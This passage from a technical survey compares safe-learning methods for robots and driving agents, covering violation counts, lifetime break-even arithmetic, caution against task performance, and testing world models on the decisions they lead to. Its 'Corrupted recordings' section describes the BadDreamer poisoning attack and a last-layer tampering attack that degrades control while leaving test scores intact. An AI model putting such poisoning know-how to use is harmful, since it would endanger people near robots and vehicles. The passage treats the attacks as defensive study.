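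## What the methods trade away, compared

FARL's operators stage failures before practice so that the robot fails less during practice. The other systems also accept one drawback to reduce another, though at different stages. In the table, "acts for real" means acting in the task's own environment, even if that environment is a game or simulation.

| System and test | Recordings | Violations in them? | What identifies danger | Acts for real while learning? | Reported violations | Finished agent |
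|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST, Car Racing | Random driving | Yes | Simulated user labels imagined clips | No | Those in the recordings not counted | Reward peaked near 1,700; other methods stayed below 1,000 |
| ReQueST, apple arena | Careful exploration by contractors | Some, by accident; none in one test | People sketch rewards for imagined clips | Only to choose settings | 3 to 20 times fewer falls than the ordinary learner | 2 of 3 apples; ordinary learner ate 3 |
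| DROPJ, Car Racing | Hand-driven episodes | Yes, some deliberate | People compare imagined clips | Only to test weights | None in training, leaving out the recordings | 0.0% of steps on grass; return 13% lower than without safety questions |
| SafeQIL | 40 human demonstrations per task | No | Unfamiliarity | Yes, for a million steps | Average cost of 29 to 70 per episode after training | Less reward than people on 3 of 4 tasks |
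| PROCO, with FISOR | Robot data with unsafe samples deleted | 100 samples kept for checking | Cost function written by a language model | No | Average cost of about 6 per episode after training | 72% less reward than without PROCO |
| UNISafe, block plucking | Trajectories from the task policy | Yes | Failure classifier and disagreement between networks | No | 20% of test runs failed; 41% without a filter | 72% success; 58% without a filter |
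| SafeDojo, real arms | Simulated trajectories and safe real demonstrations | Half of the simulated ones | Contact predictor trained on the simulator's labels | No | 3,000 simulated collisions in the recordings | 35 of 50 trials completed without contact |
| SAVED, knot-tying | 100 scripted demonstrations | No | A test supplied by people | Yes | Occasional departures from the permitted path | Tied 20 of 20 knots, faster than the demonstrations |
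| LS3, simulated tasks | Demonstrations and unsafe trajectories | Yes | Classifier trained on violations | Yes | 0.5% to 10.7% of practice runs | 65% to 99% of practice runs succeeded |
| FARL, real arm | Task, recovery and failure demonstrations | Yes, staged | World model predicts failures | Yes | 73.1% fewer failures in practice, leaving out staged ones | Higher return than the unprotected robot on 2 of 3 tasks |

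The table leaves out comma.ai's driving software, because the popularity of a driving mode doesn't measure how often it fails.

### Why the counts do not form a ranking

The units differ from row to row. A fall in the apple arena ends the episode, so it counts once. In Car Racing, every step on the grass counts, so a single excursion can add 50 to the total. The ordinary learner's 50,000 steps on the grass and about 900 falls in the arena therefore don't show that Car Racing is more dangerous.

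The percentages are also measured against different baselines. FARL's 73.1% reduction is relative to a robot that had already learned the task from demonstrations. The apple agent's reduction is relative to a learner that started with random weights, which leaves much more room for improvement. That learner's total also depends on when training stopped, and Rahtz and colleagues trained it only until its performance levelled off.

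Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that a violation rate has no stable meaning unless the study also states the rule, the period, the test conditions and the denominator, which might be episodes, distance, operating hours or opportunities for contact. They recommend counting accidents separately from measuring how long each one lasted. *SafeDojo* does this in simulation by reporting the share of episodes without a collision and the average number of steps in contact.

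Comparisons within a study avoid most of these problems because the task and the unit stay the same. We can conclude that UNISafe halved the failures in block plucking, but comparing 20% with another figure in the column doesn't show that it is safer than LS3.

### Counting violations over a system's lifetime

Most of these studies count violations at only some stages. A full count for a system deployed for N episodes has three parts:

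$$L(N) = V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{train}} + Np.$$

Here $V_{\text{data}}$ is the number of violations during data collection, and $V_{\text{train}}$ is the number while the agent practises, including during trial runs to choose its settings. The last term is the number of deployed episodes multiplied by the failure rate per episode, p.

Unsafe steps in deployment can soon outnumber those in earlier stages. In Car Racing, the agent that Kazantzidis and colleagues trained on plain preferences never touched the grass during training, by their count, while the ordinary learner spent about 50,000 steps there. But the finished agent spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass, or 63 per 1,000-step episode. At that rate, it would also reach 50,000 after about 800 episodes.

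Now compare two methods, writing V for the sum of the first two terms. Method A has fewer early violations and method B has a lower failure rate. Their totals are equal when

$$V_A + N p_A = V_B + N p_B,$$

so the break-even point is

$$N^* = \frac{V_B - V_A}{p_A - p_B}.$$

Suppose A has 100 early violations and a failure rate of 1%, while B has 900 and 0.1%. Then N* is 800/0.009, or about 89,000 episodes.

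| Deployed episodes | A: total violations | B: total violations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 910 |
| 89,000 | 990 | 989 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,100 | 1,900 |

One robot doing 100 tasks a day would take almost two and a half years to reach the break-even point, but a hundred such robots would take nine days. If all violations are equally bad, A is therefore better for a single laboratory robot and B for a widely sold product. A method with both fewer early violations and a lower failure rate is better from the start, so there is no break-even point.

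The failure rates are rarely known well enough for this calculation. If A's true rate were 0.3% instead of 1%, the break-even point would move to 400,000 episodes. Even 300 test episodes without an accident are compatible with either rate, by the rule of three.

The formula also assumes that p stays constant. Wang and colleagues warn that an update can improve performance on recent conditions while bringing back an old failure. If developers keep retraining a system, each version needs its own V, N and p.

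### When the total misleads

Adding violations together treats them all as equally harmful. Early violations may do little harm, as when a vehicle stops against the foam barriers that Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest, while deployed robots work at full speed near people. If each violation during deployment does 20 times as much harm as an early one, the break-even point in the example falls from 89,000 episodes to about 4,400. After 10,000 episodes, A has caused far fewer violations than B but nearly twice as much harm (2,100 units against 1,100).

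Weighting doesn't help if a single accident is unacceptable. The relevant quantity is then the probability of at least one such accident, which over N independent episodes is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

At a violation rate of 0.1% per episode, the chance of at least one violation is 63% after 1,000 episodes. If any violation could kill someone, neither A nor B is acceptable, and a long period of safe operation afterwards cannot make up for a death during data collection. Wang and colleagues make the related point that a change that prevents many minor contacts but makes a catastrophe more likely does not improve safety.

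Accidents may not be independent. Wang and colleagues note that robots at different sites can share a model and therefore its faults. If an update makes a thousand robots misjudge the same kind of glass door, many could hit such doors on the same day, before anyone has learned from the first accident.

### Careful data against coverage

Recording careful demonstrations causes fewer accidents but provides less information about danger. In the toy-car test by Seo and colleagues, for example, adding ten random drives to the careful ones used for training greatly improved an ordinary safety filter. Recordings of near misses can provide much of the missing information, as they did for the apple agent, if people can recognise when they are getting close to the danger.

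Cleaning the data can also reduce coverage. Emergency stops and half-hidden pedestrians are rare in driving data, so a program that deletes unusual recordings as probable errors would delete them. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping and labelling rare events that are physically plausible, and isolating recordings whose source or timing nobody can verify.

Wang and colleagues' ReSim widens coverage another way, by adding simulated bad driving, including hazardous manoeuvres, to real demonstrations. Like SafeDojo's simulated collisions, this avoids real accidents but brings back the need for a simulator.

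### Caution against task performance

A cautious agent often achieves less. DROPJ's safety questions, for example, reduced the return by 13%. Safety and performance conflict when the dangerous route is also the faster one, but safety can improve performance when an accident would get in the way of the task. SafeDojo's episodes on Level I averaged 269 steps, compared with 288 for the imitation policy it started from.

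Failure rates per episode can flatter a robot that often gives up. Wang and colleagues point out that a system can avoid collisions by stopping every task, so they recommend reporting success and safety side by side. Suppose a workplace needs 1,000 completed tasks and simply repeats any attempt that fails. The SafeLIBERO results then give the following estimates:

| Method and level | Success | Episodes with a collision | Attempts needed | Collisions expected |
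|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, Level I | 32.4% | 18.5% | 3,086 | 571 |
| SafeDojo, Level I | 64.5% | 27.2% | 1,550 | 422 |
| AEGIS, Level II | 33.1% | 11.5% | 3,021 | 347 |
| SafeDojo, Level II | 57.0% | 26.2% | 1,754 | 460 |

AEGIS has fewer collisions per episode than SafeDojo on both levels, but it needs more attempts to complete a task. On Level I, the extra attempts give it more collisions per completed task than SafeDojo. On Level II, it still has fewer. Which measure to use depends on the job. A hospital that needs a fixed number of deliveries should count collisions per delivery, while a household that can do the task by hand after one failed attempt should count them per attempt.

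### Human labour against machine exploration

People can avoid dangers that a machine would discover by accident, but their time is limited. Recording for the apple arena, a game with three apples, took 160 person-hours. During one round of feedback, some contractors reported mild motion sickness from a delay in the interface. Rahtz and colleagues advise spreading such monotonous work over many people.

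The work also grows with the number of dangers. DROPJ needed 500 comparisons for grass alone, 1,000 for grass and potholes, and 1,500 for grass, potholes and other cars.

Leaving exploration to a machine saves labour, but it can cause accidents or require more computing time. LS3 found faster routes than its demonstrators did, but it violated constraints in the process. ReQueST's search inside the world model caused no accidents, but it took hours to produce clips that a person driving in the same model could produce in minutes.

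Kazantzidis and colleagues mapped which situations the two sets of clips covered and found that ReQueST's clips, though less varied, included a few situations that the person had missed. The researchers think these situations are rare and that the agent doesn't need to prioritise them. That is reasonable for driving performance, but rare situations may matter a great deal for safety. They suggest having a person explore first, then running a few rounds of machine search to fill the gaps, which would limit the resource-intensive search to what the person had missed.

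### Safe behaviour near the danger

Nearly all these methods depend on someone who behaved safely near the danger. The apple agent needed people who had walked close to the edge, and SAVED needed demonstrations that reached the goal within the permitted region. Constraint inference needs demonstrators who had a reason to enter a forbidden area but stayed out. FARL's recovery policy learned from people backing away from a failure. The original ReQueST is an exception because it learned Car Racing from random driving that included violations.

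These methods need recordings of safe behaviour, which limits where they can be used. A factory where people have worked carefully around a hot press for years has suitable recordings or can make them. But nobody may be able to demonstrate safe behaviour for a new chemical process whose dangers aren't understood. A filter such as UNISafe can then treat unfamiliar states as dangerous, but it still needs a safe way to stop and recordings of normal operation.

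The methods differ more on whether they need examples of failure:

| Examples of failure | Methods | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not required | Apple agent, CoCoRL, SAVED, SafeQIL | People mark the approach to danger, state the rule, or supply safe behaviour to stay close to |
| Helpful | UNISafe | Uncertainty covers some dangers that the failure classifier has not learned |
| Part of the method as tested | SafeDojo, LS3, FARL | A network learns to recognise or predict the failure itself |
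| Unclear | DROPJ | Its recordings included violations, and no test removed them |

Much of this difference comes from the kind of label. A person can mark "too close" in a recording where nothing went wrong, but a contact label requires a recording in which contact occurred. SAVED and SafeQIL do without examples of failure, but SAVED needs someone to specify which states are allowed, and SafeQIL enters unsafe states during practice.

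### Corrupted recordings

These studies mostly assume that nobody has deliberately falsified the recordings, even if the people who made them were careless. Wang and colleagues describe an attack called BadDreamer that breaks this assumption. The attacker adds a rider to the video frames that a driving model receives as input, but not to the later frames it has to predict, so the model learns to predict that a rider in plain view will disappear. A driving policy that learned from the corrupted model planned paths that did not avoid the rider. The test compared planned paths with recordings and did not involve a moving car.

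Such an attack would especially harm methods that rely on people judging imagined clips, because the labeller would see an empty road and mark it as safe.

Ordinary checks, such as scoring a model's predictions on held-out data, may miss a dangerous fault in a corrupted model. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, researchers altered the last layer of a model used to balance a pole on a moving cart. Control became much worse, but the model's score on held-out data did not. The attack required direct access to the model.

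Kazantzidis and colleagues partly defend against wrong labels by training several reward models on answers known to be correct. They then ask the person to recheck a new answer if it differs from the models' average prediction or if the models' predictions differ from each other. In a preliminary test, this easily caught clear oversights. It would not catch mistakes already in the trusted answers, and it checks the labels rather than the video.

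Recordings can also be misleading without an attacker. Recovery RL relabels its data to pair the proposed action with the actual result, even if the robot carried out a different action. This helps its task policy, but a world model trained on such pairs could learn that moving forward at a cliff edge is harmless. Wang and colleagues explain that a model of the physical environment needs the action the robot carried out. A developer who trains the policy and the world model from the same log should record both the proposed and the executed action.

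### Testing decisions as well as predictions

Wang and colleagues propose testing whether a world model's errors change what the agent chooses. The tester starts from one state, runs the same set of plans in the world model and in an independent reference, and compares the results. The reference can be a separate simulator or a controlled physical test. Here is an example with invented scores for a robot reaching past a glass:

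| Plan | World model's score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| Reach straight across | 9 | −20 (hits the glass) |
| Go around | 7 | 7 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

The world model selects the first plan, although the second is the best safe one. The loss from this choice, called *selection regret*, is

$$U_{\text{ref}}(\tau^*) - U_{\text{ref}}(\hat\tau) = 7-(-20)=27,$$

where τ* is the best feasible plan according to the reference and τ̂ is the plan that the world model selects. If the model's only error had been to give "wait" a score of 5, the robot would still have gone around and the regret would be zero. The test should also report how many unsafe plans the model classifies as safe, and how often the set contains no safe plan at all. Even a perfect ranking is useless in that last case.

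Without a hand-built simulator, the reference has to be a physical test, perhaps with a plastic cup in place of the glass. Such tests are practical for a few dozen plans but not for the thousands that a planner considers in an hour, so the tester has to choose the situations well.

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting results on a standard card that lists each hazard and its severity, who or what judged the outcome, the amount of exposure, and the exact versions of the model and controller. They would keep four kinds of test separate: normal operation, natural changes in conditions, rare hazards, and deliberate attacks. A combined result would depend on how many tests of each kind the researchers ran.

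Wang and colleagues also recommend comparing each new version with the previous one on a fixed set of situations, with pass marks set before anyone sees the results. If the new version fails after release, developers should be able to restore the whole earlier combination of model, planner and safety filter within a set time. Restoring the model alone may not be enough, because a filter tuned to one model's uncertainty can miss dangers when paired with another. The field has not yet validated these recommendations as standards.
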